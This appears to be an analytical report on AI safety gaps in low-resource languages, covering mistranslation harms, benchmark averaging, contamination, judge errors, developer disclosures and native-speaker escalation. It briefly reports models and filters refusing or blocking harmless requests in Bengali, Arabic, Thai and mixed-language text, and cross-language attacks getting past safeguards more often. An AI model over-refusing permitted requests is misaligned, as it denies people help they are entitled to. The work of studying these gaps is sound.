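For their systematic review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (August 2026) selected 50 papers on the safety of models in multilingual or low-resource settings from about 1,500. They found that models are persistently less safe in languages with less data. They attribute this to uneven training text, too little preference data from native speakers, poor transfer from English and tests that ignore local culture.

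The review is good evidence that the gap appears in many languages and with many methods. It doesn't give a single figure for the gap's size, because the studies used different models, prompts and judges. Many of the studies measure deliberate attacks rather than ordinary use. The review shares much of its team with the Yoruba study, so the two are not fully independent.

Some of the 50 studies concern harm to people who are not trying to attack the model. Lemofouet and colleagues cite 2025 research by Inuwa-Dutse in which gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, gave answers in Hausa that described toxic local products as safe for people. A refusal test translated from English would probably miss this, because the question is harmless and the danger comes from a false answer about a product sold locally.

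Other studies in the review show that developers can strengthen the classifiers around a model. SEALGuard, a classifier for Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of successful defence by 48% over Llama Guard, a widely used classifier. LionGuard 2, built for Singapore and its mix of languages, outperformed commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks. For most low-resource languages, translating text into English before classifying it worked better than using a multilingual classifier. A product could therefore protect users well even if its underlying model is weak in their language, provided the company has added such a classifier.

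Companies can also accidentally make a model less safe when they adapt it to a new language. The review cites a 2025 experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which further training on a new language reduced a model's safety, even when all the training text was harmless. A local company that improves a chatbot's Hausa would need to retest the chatbot's safety.

### From failed tests to people harmed

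A failure rate in a test is not a count of harm. For a bad answer to hurt someone, a person has to ask a risky question, receive the bad answer and act on it. An invented example shows how much the other steps can matter:

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Risky medical questions | 10,000 (1%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| Unsafe answers to them | 200 (2%) | 120 (6%) |
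| People who act on the answer and come to harm | 2 (1%) | 6 (5%) |

Safety tests measure only the share of unsafe answers, usually for requests that few ordinary people make, so they can misjudge how much more harm users of one language face than users of another. Suppose a model is three times as likely to give an unsafe answer in the first language when tested. The rate of harm per conversation could be 30 times as high if people who use that language ask more medical questions and have fewer chances to catch a mistake. The ratio could also be less than three if, for example, they distrust answers in clumsy Swahili or confirm them with a pharmacist.

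One in four chatbot conversations touches on health and wellness, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. The report also warns that the gap between English and other languages in AI systems for mental health is growing, and that adding translation to an English system loses cultural context.

### Medical mistranslation

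The best-known examples of dangerous errors outside English come from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides", according to the *Preliminary Report*. The panel calls such errors potentially life-threatening.

Two later publications repeat the panel's examples, so the three accounts amount to one piece of evidence. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) takes the antibiotics error from the panel. *AI Safety Is Designed in the West, and Failing Users Everywhere* (Chandran, 2026), an article for the technology news site Rest of World, lists all three errors in almost the panel's words. The panel credits the examples to an earlier source but does not name the translation system, give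 an error rate or describe a patient who was harmed. The examples show that such errors occur, but not how often, or whether current chatbots make them.

Research on Tigrinya makes frequent errors in that language plausible. *Natural Language Processing for Tigrinya* (2025), a survey, reports that most translation studies had fewer than 20,000 pairs of matching sentences to train on, and that mistranslation and omission remained frequent. Language experts who examined machine translation for *TIGQA* (2024), a set of Tigrinya questions and answers, found mistranslation was the most common problem.

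More recent evidence covers other African languages. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examines machine translation of text that people need in an emergency, including translations into English by Google's Gemini. Gemini translated a phrase in Dinka, a language of South Sudan, as "What is the name you have been given in the sugar?" when it meant "and with your history of diabetes". In one Kanuri example, the translation meant the opposite of the original. Errors in Nigerian Fulfulde were fewer and milder, and a reader could work some of them out from context, such as "breath runs out" for shortness of breath.

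The garbled Dinka sentence may be less dangerous than the Tigrinya errors. A nurse who reads it will know something has gone wrong and look for an interpreter. But she could not tell from the word "diabetes" that the patient had said "gonorrhoea". As models become more fluent in a language, obvious errors should become rarer, and the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

Serious translation errors also occur in languages with much more data, including Arabic. *Google Translate Error Analysis for Mental Healthcare Information* (2024) looked at translations of British health service pages into five languages. The researchers counted nine critical errors in Arabic, seven in Romanian and three in Persian, but none in Spanish or Turkish. They judged that the seven in Romanian could put a patient's life at risk. Translation systems have changed since then, so the counts are mainly of historical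 interest.

All of these studies concern translation, whereas a chatbot usually writes its answer directly in the user's language. The two tasks overlap, since both require the right medical term, but a system can be good at one and bad at the other. We also can't tell from either kind of error what the reader did next.

Any account of harm must also consider the people AI systems help. The *Preliminary Report* describes an AI application that gave health workers in Rwanda clinical support, with translation into and from Kinyarwanda. The health workers responded positively. Studies of similar support in Kenya found better outcomes for patients, but the system there worked in English. For someone far from a clinic, an imperfect answer in Swahili may be better than none. The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes use unless developers have adapted, limited and tested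 them for the local language and culture. That rule is reasonable for a hospital, but it gives little guidance to someone who has a general chatbot on their phone and nobody else to ask.

### Why reports of harm are scarce

Counting incidents by language in AI incident databases would be of limited use because, as Gaikwad objects, the databases draw mostly on English-language news. If a database contained 500 incidents in English and five in Hausa, the difference might reflect the number of journalists rather than the number of injuries. To be useful, a database would have to record the language the person used with the system separately from the language of the news report.

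Complaints to companies have a similar bias. When the Oxford Internet Institute's *Unequal Risk, Unequal Reward* appeared, OpenAI's system for reporting problems was available only in English, though that may have changed. A person who got bad advice in Tigrinya would have had to recognise the mistake, find the form and describe the problem in English.

Orembo separates model risks, such as deception or help with cyberattacks, from deployment risks, which arise when institutions use a system in a particular society. Language failures are deployment risks. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country where nobody tested it in the local language and patients have no way to challenge a decision. AI safety institutes mainly test for model risks, so they rarely collect evidence of language failures.

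These biases all make harm in low-resource languages harder to see, but they are not evidence that such harm is common. The small number of documented cases is consistent with either widespread harm or very little.

### The precedent of Facebook in Myanmar

Social media companies have faced a similar problem. *AI companies are at risk of making Silicon Valley's harmful mistakes*, an essay that also quotes Chandran's Tigrinya examples, compares AI developers with Facebook in Myanmar. Facebook pursued growth there without hiring enough staff for local needs. According to the essay, the use of Facebook contributed significantly to the genocide of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, though Facebook was not its source. The Swahili advertisements that Facebook approved before Kenya's 2022 elections suggest that moderation outside English was weak in more than one country.

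AI developers most resemble other technology companies in their incentives. A technology company can gain millions of users in a country before it has staff who can read what those users see. More users bring in revenue immediately, while poor oversight mainly harms people far from the company's headquarters. AI developers have the same incentive to release a model everywhere and check it thoroughly in only a few languages.

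The comparison with Facebook is weaker on how harm spreads. A Facebook post can reach thousands of people and incite them to act together, whereas a chatbot's answer normally goes to one person. A bad answer about paracetamol can still injure a child. Chatbots can also help people write propaganda, but those people need another channel to distribute it.

Journalists and human rights groups could find hateful Facebook posts in Burmese because many were public. Only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, so outsiders may not notice even a common failure. The company is also more directly responsible for a chatbot's dangerous answer, because the answer comes from its own model, whereas Facebook failed to remove hateful posts that users wrote.

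Today's models can read many languages that moderation software of the 2010s handled badly, so checking Burmese or Swahili is now cheaper. What happened in Myanmar is a good reason to ask who reads the output in each language, but we can't infer from it how much harm chatbots are doing.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would come from the conversations that companies already hold. A developer could draw a random sample in each language, with privacy protections, and have native speakers label whether each answer that reached users was harmful, whether the model had interpreted the question correctly and whether it had refused a reasonable request. OpenAI already assigns each user a main language for its adoption statistics, so it could also break down these results by main language.

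Comparing the rates of rare failures in two languages requires large samples. Suppose one English conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful answer and the rate in Swahili is twice as high. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, reviewers would have to read about 23,500 conversations in each language. If they looked only at health questions and the rates were 2% and 4%, about 1,140 in each language would be enough. Sampling only the riskiest subjects would make the review practical, but the result would apply only to those subjects.

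Outsiders could run a matched test on the finished products, with the classifiers switched on. The prompts should include ordinary questions from people who might come to harm, as well as malicious requests. For *AlbanianLLMSafety*, Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026) wrote 2,951 short prompts of both kinds in Albanian, some from the point of view of a young or vulnerable user. They have not published results for any model, and the prompts are in standard Albanian, without the dialects and slang that many people use.

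The grading would need to cover more than refusals. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a project by Mozilla.ai, sets out policies in English and Farsi for advice to asylum seekers. Under these policies, an answer must be accurate, practical and mindful of dangers such as detention. Similar criteria for medicine would catch an answer that gives the wrong dose, as well as one that gives the correct dose of a syrup that local pharmacies don't sell.

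Running the same prompts through the model alone and through the full product would show where protection fails. If the model gave many more harmful answers in Swahili but the product blocked nearly all of them, Swahili users would be about as safe as English users, provided the product did not also block answers they needed. If the product let the harmful answers through, the developer would have to improve the classifier, the model or both.

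Even these tests would measure only chatbots' answers, not the injuries that might result from them. To learn about injuries, clinics and poison centres in several countries would have to ask patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice and in which language. They would also need to know how many people in the area used chatbots in each language, because ten injuries among 10,000 users is a rate 100 times higher than ten among a million.

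## What leaderboards, benchmarks and audits leave unseen

A hospital or ministry that wants to know whether a chatbot is safe in Swahili cannot read the company's chat logs. It has to rely on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), leaderboards that rank models by test scores or visitors' votes, and the developers' own system cards. A language gap may not show up in these sources because an average hides it, nobody tested the language, the test was translated from English and misses local harms, or the judge grading the answers passes harmful ones.

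### Averages across languages

Suppose 90% of a developer's test prompts are in English and 10% are in other languages. The model gives harmful answers to 2% of the English prompts and 12% of the others. The pooled failure rate is:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

The model fails six times as often outside English, but its overall failure rate is only one percentage point above its English rate. If half the prompts were in other languages, which is closer to the mix of ChatGPT's users, the overall rate would be 7%.

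Pooling also favors improvements in English over larger reductions in the failure rate in other languages. Halving the English failure rate would lower the headline rate to 2.1%, while halving the rate in other languages would lower it only to 2.4%. Yet the first change prevents 10 harmful answers per 1,000 English prompts, and the second prevents 60 per 1,000 prompts in other languages. Reporting English and other languages separately helps, but the 12% for other languages is itself an average that could come from four languages at 5% and a fifth at 40%.

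Safety classifiers can perform far worse in one language than in another. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, Journal of Online Trust and Safety) reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety. One of these, RabakBench, tests safety classifiers in four languages of Singapore. The classifier WildGuard had an F1 score of 78.89 out of 100 in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and 2.32 in Tamil. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 66.50 in Singlish and 0.06 in Chinese. An average over the four languages would hide these gaps.

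Most researchers who build multilingual safety tests publish results by language. Mustafa and Wu rated each benchmark from 0 to 2 on nine features, and 19 of the 27 safety benchmarks got full marks for reporting results by language. All seven that scored zero cover a single language, so they had nothing to break down. The ratings are approximate, because a second reviewer who rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks gave exactly the same rating only 51% of the time. Even so, companies and leaderboards seem to do most of the pooling across languages afterwards, when they condense the results into one number.

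Arenas pool votes in a similar way. Suppose 76.3% of an arena's votes are on English conversations, the share of English in the LMSYS-Chat-1M sample, and voters prefer model A to model B in 55% of English comparisons but only 40% of those in other languages. A then wins 51.4% of all votes and ranks above B. If only half the votes were in English, A would win 47.5% and rank below B, although neither model had changed. An arena could publish a separate ranking for each language, but it would need enough votes in each.

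Organizers can choose the mix of languages in a leaderboard that uses fixed tests. La Leaderboard covers varieties of Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America. Mustafa and Wu gave it full marks for both reporting results by language and involving speakers, but it ranks models by capability, not safety.

### Languages with no test, or only one

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research India, is the broadest count of multilingual tests. It surveys 51 benchmarks made up of 242 datasets, using details that Claude Opus 4.6 extracted from each paper and the team then checked by hand. The datasets cover 219 languages, about 3% of the world's more than 7,000. Of these, 36% appear in only one benchmark, so nobody can check the result against a second one. Some of the missing languages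 will have tests outside the survey, but Oceania, which has more than 1,400 living languages, contributed only two.

A language on the list may still have no safety test. Uppadhyay and colleagues sorted tests into 15 kinds of task. The ten languages with the most data had tests for a median of 14 kinds, while the 160 with less data typically had one to three. In the group with the least data, translation and the classification of text by sentiment or subject made up more than half of all testing, and safety and toxicity made up 1%. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had evaluated its model in such a language without having tested the model's safety.

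The gaps include some of ChatGPT's fastest-growing languages, such as Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese. Mustafa and Wu list Central Asia among the regions largely absent from safety evaluation, and Uppadhyay and colleagues found the script used for Burmese in at most three benchmarks.

Mustafa and Wu found that low-resource languages were the main subject of seven of the 27 safety benchmarks, compared with nine of the ten tests of general ability. These figures overstate the difference, because they included those ten tests as examples of good method. The comparison still shows that researchers know how to collect original test material in these languages and have done so less often for safety.

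Cohere's *Global MMLU*, a multilingual version of an English general-knowledge exam, covers 42 languages, and people have verified its content. AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 areas of harm but only three languages (Chinese, English and French). The Frontier Model Forum reports plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. These would add several hundred million speakers, but no language that originated in Africa.

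Even where a language has a safety test, the test may leave out the way people usually write it. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 use only the standard written form. IndoSafety, an Indonesian benchmark, found that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese or Sundanese. Another benchmark, CSRT, mixed several languages within one sentence and found that attacks succeeded 46.7% more often than in English alone. CSRT tested deliberate attacks, but many people in Singapore, India and Nigeria mix languages in ordinary messages.

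### Tests translated from English

Translation is the cheapest way to cover many languages, and it is common. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset as one entry and found that 56% of entries were translations, 36% were original material and 8% were partly adapted. PolyGuard, a safety classifier for 17 languages, was trained on 1.91 million examples, 77% of which were machine-translated from English.

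Translation can introduce errors into a benchmark before any model is tested. SafetyBench first used ChatGPT to translate its questions between Chinese and English. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and softened some unsafe answers, so SafetyBench switched to a translation service from the Chinese company Baidu. It also dropped all questions on politically sensitive topics, because the right answers differed between the two languages. LinguaSafe, another benchmark, combined machine translation, rewriting by a language model and human correction. This cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay.

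Even a perfectly translated benchmark tests only for the harms on the English list. Mustafa and Wu found that 12 of the 27 safety benchmarks use Western categories of harm unchanged, while seven use locally developed categories. CultureGuard, a classifier whose makers describe its data as culturally adapted, replaced American Social Security numbers with India's Aadhaar identity numbers but kept the original list of harms. IndoSafety added seven Indonesian categories, including regional separatism and supernatural beliefs, that are not on the widely used MLCommons list.

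Local categories also need scrutiny. A test that treats discussion of separatism as unsafe could reward a model for refusing legitimate political questions. That depends on who wrote the category and how they worded the prompts, which is Olofsson's point about control.

The strongest figures on what simpler tests miss come from China. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53% of the prompts in FLAMES, a benchmark built around Chinese values, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% in two other Chinese-language tests. Mustafa and Wu take this as a sign that a model can pass translated tests and fail on local values. But the difference doesn't isolate the effect of translation or of culture, because the FLAMES prompts were also more adversarial and all three tests were in Chinese. A fairer comparison would use translated and local prompts of equal difficulty.

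#### Contamination

A model may have seen the test questions during training, and can then recall answers instead of working them out. Translated tests inherit this risk, called contamination, from their English originals. Uppadhyay and colleagues cite 2024 research by Yao and colleagues which found that contamination carries over between languages. Ordinary checks search the training text for the same wording, so they miss questions that the model saw in a different language.

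Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models of up to 32 billion parameters for contamination. They had another model write nine paraphrases of each question. If a model did significantly better on the original wording than on the paraphrases, they flagged that combination of model and language.

| Test | Subject | Combinations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X | Recognising paraphrases | 67.9% |
| MGSM | Mathematics | 45.5% |
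| AfriMGSM | Mathematics in African languages | 21.0% |
| Global MMLU | General knowledge | 1.7% |
| INCLUDE | Regional knowledge | 1.0% |

The method would flag up to about 5% of combinations by chance, so the last two results are not evidence of contamination. MGSM is a bigger concern because it is one of the three multilingual tests developers cite most often.

A low contamination rate is less reassuring in a low-resource language, because the model that wrote the paraphrases may have written worse ones, making the comparison noisier and contamination harder to detect. This method for finding faulty tests therefore has the same weakness as an AI judge, and Uppadhyay and colleagues recommend validating it separately in each language.

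Safety tests whose prompts have long been public, such as MultiJail, carry the same risk as these tests of ability. The Forum recommends keeping some test sets private and replacing questions regularly.

### Errors in grading

Publishing results by language does not help if the grades are wrong. If the judge flagged only half of the harmful answers outside English and raised no false alarms, the 12% failure rate in the pooling example would appear as 6%.

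Graders can also flag harmless text as harmful. In RTP-LX, a test of toxicity in 28 languages, the small model Gemma 2B labelled up to 40% of harmless texts as toxic, while Llama Guard made almost no such mistakes. A test that used Gemma 2B as its judge would make a model look much more toxic than it is.

False alarms can be even more common in filters that try to stop attacks by rejecting text that a language model scores as statistically unusual. In CSRT, these filters blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of harmless questions that mixed languages. Such a filter would get an excellent score on a benchmark made up only of harmful requests. Only five of the 27 safety benchmarks systematically measure how often harmless requests are refused or flagged, and one of the five covers only English. Another, LinguaSafe, found that Claude gave fewer harmful answers in Arabic and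 Thai than in English, but also refused more harmless requests.

### What developers disclose

Uppadhyay and colleagues also examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 models released between 2024 and 2026. Developers reported no multilingual tests for 35% of the models. They reported safety results in more than one language for only four: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and Command A and Tiny Aya from Cohere. The earlier count by Yong and colleagues, five of 24 reports, used different criteria but was also low.

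Developers of open-weight models disclosed more than developers of closed models, averaging 2.47 against 0.75 on a five-point scale for transparency about languages and contamination. None of the eight closed models came with a breakdown of the languages in its training data.

The largest developers differ in how much they say about safety outside English. The figures below for Claude Mythos Preview come from *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card.

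| Developer and model | Safety results covering other languages | Languages named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% of responses to harmful requests were harmless, with "minimal differences" between languages | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 96.34%, averaged over the languages | The same seven |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | One "Multilingual Safety" result from automated tests | None ("multiple languages") |
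| OpenAI, GPT and gpt-oss models in the Microsoft survey | None, according to Uppadhyay and colleagues | None |

The survey probably predates GPT-6 Astra, so the last row may not describe OpenAI's current practice. It also lists no Gemini model as having multilingual safety results, although the Gemini 3.1 Pro card includes one such result. The survey may have covered only older versions, or excluded that result because the card doesn't name the languages.

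Anthropic's result is much easier to interpret than Google's because Anthropic lists the languages. But small differences between languages, averaged over many subjects, can still hide a serious failure on one subject. Mythos Preview scored high overall but failed on more than 25% of requests about illegal drugs. Readers know about that weakness because Anthropic published results by subject.

The same weakness in a single language would be much harder to see. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 16 policy areas in seven languages, or 112 combinations. If each combination had the same number of prompts, a rise in the failure rate from 4% to 40% in one policy area in Hindi would lower the overall score by about 0.3 points and the Hindi score by 2.25. Only a table that breaks down results by both policy area and language would show it.

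The overview of harmlessness results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) describes changes by subject but does not compare languages. The model did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances, and better in long conversations about biological weapons.

Anthropic reports ability in more detail. Its *Multilingual support*, a guide for software developers, gives separate scores for many languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, which are not among the seven in the safety tests. Swahili scores range from 94.0% to 99.2% depending on the model, and Yoruba scores from 87.0% to 98.5%. Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Korean, which are among the seven, all score at least 96.6% on every model. The safety tests therefore leave out the languages in which Anthropic's figures show the weakest performance.

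The gap in ability appears to have narrowed. In an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, which used an exam professionally translated from English, the best Yoruba score was 80.3%. If the two editions are comparable, Claude now understands Yoruba far better. That is good for Yoruba speakers, but it is also a reason to test safety in Yoruba, since Anyanwu's team found that a model that understands more can also give more harmful answers.

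Readers of any of these cards would also need to know who or what graded the answers and how often the grader was right in each language. An outside auditor who reuses the same tests and graders will miss the same failures, whatever the law requires the audit to cover.

Public promises have not yet changed this. Tech Policy Press' *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* warns that the voluntary New Delhi commitments could become a box-checking exercise. Companies could meet a loosely worded promise to evaluate models in more languages just by translating another exam.

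### Dangerous capabilities and the limits of coverage

The stakes are highest in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. According to the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief, these tests are especially concentrated in English. An English test can miss safeguard failures that occur in other languages. It can also underestimate what the model knows, because some technical knowledge is available mainly in those languages.

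The Forum wants these tests to measure uplift, meaning how much more a person could do with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. That requires a separate baseline for each language, including what a web search in that language would find. If little information on a subject exists in a language, the same answer from a model may help an attacker more than it would in English. An answer that carries little risk in a country with strict controls on biological materials may also be more dangerous in a country where controls are weak.

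The Forum's advice on grading is to check AI judges and report results in each language. The Forum also asks developers to report how testers drew out the answers and how often human raters disagreed, and not to rely solely on machine-translated tests. It says native speakers should carry out the attacks and also try mixing languages, scripts and levels of fluency.

Testing models for weapons risks in multiple languages is difficult. A grader needs to be fluent in the language and expert in a field such as virology, and few people are both. The test questions can contain dangerous details, which any additional translator or translation service could leak. Export controls may also restrict who can read the questions. The Forum therefore proposes that developers keep the sensitive questions private and publish their methods and overall results.

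The strongest objection to wider testing is that nobody can do all this in 7,000 languages. The Forum's proposed tiers, from full testing to a minimum level of safety, are a reasonable response. However, one criterion for the top tier is the availability of resources. Used alone, it would direct the most testing to languages that already have the most data, and low-resource languages would stay in the bottom tier because nobody had tested them. The Forum also does not define the minimum, so a developer could claim to meet it with a handful of translated prompts.

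Developers could afford a basic safety test in many more than seven languages. If a model gives no harmful answers to 300 varied prompts, a developer can be about 95% confident that the model's failure rate on prompts of that kind is below 1%. If two native speakers each spent two minutes labelling every answer, the work would take 20 hours per language. RTP-LX paid the professionals who adapted its prompts for other cultures between $19 and $54 an hour. At those rates, labelling would cost about $380 to $1,080 per language, or $38,000 to $108,000 for 100 languages.

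Writing the prompts, training the reviewers and repeating the work for each new model would add to the cost, and tests on weapons would cost far more. But these sums are small for a company that sells its model worldwide. A developer could choose the first 100 languages from its usage records, though it would still need to look for jailbreaks in a wider range of languages.

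## Review and escalation by native speakers

Two native speakers can label 300 test answers in a few days, but a popular chatbot may write far more than that in Swahili every day. Native-speaker escalation is a way to choose which few answers people read and to use what the reviewers find.

### From an automated verdict to a person and back

Suppose the chatbot tells the mother in Dar es Salaam to give her two-year-old the adult dose of paracetamol. An escalation system would handle the conversation in four steps:

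1. An AI judge reads the answer, labels it acceptable or harmful, and gives a confidence score. Here it passes the answer with 58% confidence.
2. A rule decides whether a person should look. If the rule covers every medical answer passed with less than 70% confidence, this one goes to a Swahili-speaking nurse.
3. The nurse labels the answer harmful, records the reason (an adult dose for a child) and writes a correct answer.
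4. The developer adds her label to the data for training or testing the judge. Her answer and the chatbot's form a new preference pair for the reward model.

The nurse should not see the judge's verdict before she decides. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on confident language models in several languages. The developer should also keep some of the nurse's labels for testing only, because testing the judge on cases it was trained on would overstate its accuracy.

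The escalation rule affects what the judge can learn. If native speakers label only low-confidence cases, the judge improves on cases like those, but its high-confidence mistakes never enter the training data.

### Which conversations a reviewer should see

Low confidence is the most studied reason for escalating a case. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had AI judges choose the better of two answers and accepted a verdict only if the judge's confidence reached a threshold. They set the threshold using 500 comparisons that people had already labelled, starting with a very strict one and lowering it for as long as they could be statistically confident that accepted verdicts would agree with people often enough. If a judge's confidence was too low, the case went to a stronger judge, and if the strongest judge's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict. With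 a target of 90% agreement on text summaries, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. It judged 55.7% of the pairs, and the rest would have needed a person.

*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies a similar idea to choosing among more than two answers. The LLM judge first makes a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people would prefer, then picks a winner only if it can certify that choice as reliable.

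These methods need a confidence score that is low when the judge is wrong. In one of Jung's tests, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence differed from its rate of agreement with people by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because it was overconfident. The gap fell to under ten points when the judge imitated five different annotators and its confidence was measured by how much the imitations agreed.

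*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests a newer, inexpensive judge. In one setting, a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On prose with no reference answer, every judge tested did little better than chance but was still confident. Most chatbot conversations also have no reference answer.

Using one threshold for all languages can also hide poor verdicts in some of them. Suppose 90% of the accepted verdicts are in English, where they agree with people 95% of the time, and 10% are in Swahili, where they agree 45% of the time. Overall agreement is 90%, so the system meets a 90% target even though the Swahili verdicts are worse than a coin toss. Agreement is also the wrong target when harm is rare. If 3% of answers are harmful, a judge that confidently passes everything agrees with people 97% of the time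 and never escalates anything.

A shared threshold can also divide reviewers' time unevenly. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) ran a small model in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, and sent the half of the cases where it was least confident to a larger model. The share sent on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five of nine settings, so the threshold did not always disadvantage the low-resource languages. Giving every language the same quota removed the difference and changed overall accuracy by less than one point. The study used only small models and multiple-choice questions. For human review, equal quotas would be a sensible start, but a language in which the judge misses more harm should get more than an equal share.

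Disagreement between two judges can expose some confident mistakes. Suppose the first judge misses 150 harmful answers and the second also misses half of all harmful answers. If their mistakes are independent, the second will flag about 75 of the 150 for a reviewer. If the second judge misses 80% of what the first one misses, because both learned from similar data, only 30 will reach a reviewer. In Hossen and colleagues' hardest test, the small and large models from the same family were both wrong on about two-thirds of the questions. A second judge from another company is therefore a better choice than one from the same family, though it may share the same gaps in Swahili.

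A developer can also escalate by topic, whatever the judges conclude. Questions about children's medicines, suicide or asylum claims might always go to a reviewer. The topics have to be narrow because, by the UN panel's count, about a quarter of chatbot conversations touch on health. An automated system also has to recognise the topic, and it may miss a question about an overdose if the user writes in slang.

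User complaints can reveal mistakes that every automated system missed. Euronews (2026) reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that handles disputes between users and social media platforms, reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them. The hate speech complaints came mainly from France, followed by Belgium and Italy, so a company that relied on them would learn most about a few languages. Users also can't report mistakes they don't notice, so the mother in Dar es Salaam has no reason to complain if she believes the dose is right.

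Complaints work better when they come from people with relevant expertise. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts about 654,000 user notices of allegedly illegal content in the first half of 2025, about 19% of which led Meta to remove or restrict something. For "trusted flaggers", which are expert organisations approved by national authorities, the share was 79% of 401 notices. Because of a technical fault, Meta left out another 339 trusted flagger notices, none of which led to removal, so the true share could be as low as 43%. An AI developer could give clinics and legal aid groups a similar channel.

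Random sampling is inefficient at finding harm, since most of the conversations it selects are harmless. But it does not depend on the judge's confidence, the topic or a user's willingness to complain, so it can uncover kinds of harm nobody had thought to look for. It is also the simplest way to estimate how much the other rules miss.

### What still gets through

In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 Swahili conversations, 300 contain a harmful answer. The judge flags half of the 300, along with 200 acceptable answers. Reviewers read everything the judge flagged and everything it passed with low confidence:

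| Judge's verdict | Conversations | Harmful | Read by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 150 | All |
| Passed, low confidence | 500 | 50 | All |
| Passed, high confidence | 9,150 | 100 | None |

If the reviewers make no mistakes, escalation raises the share of harmful answers found from half to two-thirds. The reviewers never see the other 100 harmful answers, because the judge was confident that they were acceptable. These may well include subtle harms. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a test in 28 languages in which AI judges struggled with microaggressions and other harm that depends on context.

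If reviewers also read a random 2% of the 9,150 conversations, or 183, they can expect to find about two of the 100 harmful answers. Applying that rate of 1.1% to the whole group gives the correct estimate of about 100. But the estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to about 360, and there is a 13% chance that reviewers find no harmful answers. After ten such batches, with about 20 harmful answers found, the interval narrows to roughly 60–155 per batch.

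Given time, the audit can therefore reveal the error rate, but it misses about 98 of the 100 cases. Reviewers would have to read about 8,200 random conversations to find 90 of them. It would be better to search for cases similar to the two they found. If both answers gave an adult dose for a child, the developer can look for every Swahili answer about children's medicines and correct the fault in the model.

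The developer must also avoid treating the reviewers' caseload as typical. Of the 850 escalated conversations, 200 (about 24%) were harmful, compared with 3% of the whole batch.

### How many labels a check needs

Before relying on a judge to sort conversations, a developer needs to know how often it is wrong in each language. For a simple random sample, the number of human labels needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

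Here p is the expected discrepancy rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. The joint government test found a discrepancy rate near 15% in Telugu. For that rate and a margin of five percentage points, the formula gives about 196 labels. Fifty languages would need about 9,800 labels. At two minutes each, that is about 330 hours of work, which a large developer could easily afford.

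However, the developer could estimate sensitivity only roughly from those labels. If 5% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten harmful ones. A judge that caught five of the ten could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 19% to 81%. To measure a sensitivity near 50% to within ten points, the developer needs about 96 harmful answers, and would have to label about 1,900 random answers to find them. For 50 languages, the developer would have to label about 96,000 answers.

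*SingGuard* (2026) shows why overall accuracy is not enough to judge a safety classifier. In its multilingual tests, several classifiers still had good accuracy outside English, but their sensitivity fell so sharply that they missed too many unsafe prompts.

The developer can fix this by including more harmful answers in the sample. It could draw more conversations about risky topics or more that a second judge flagged, or it could have native speakers write harmful answers for the judge to assess. The sample must also include answers the judge passed, or the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 100%.

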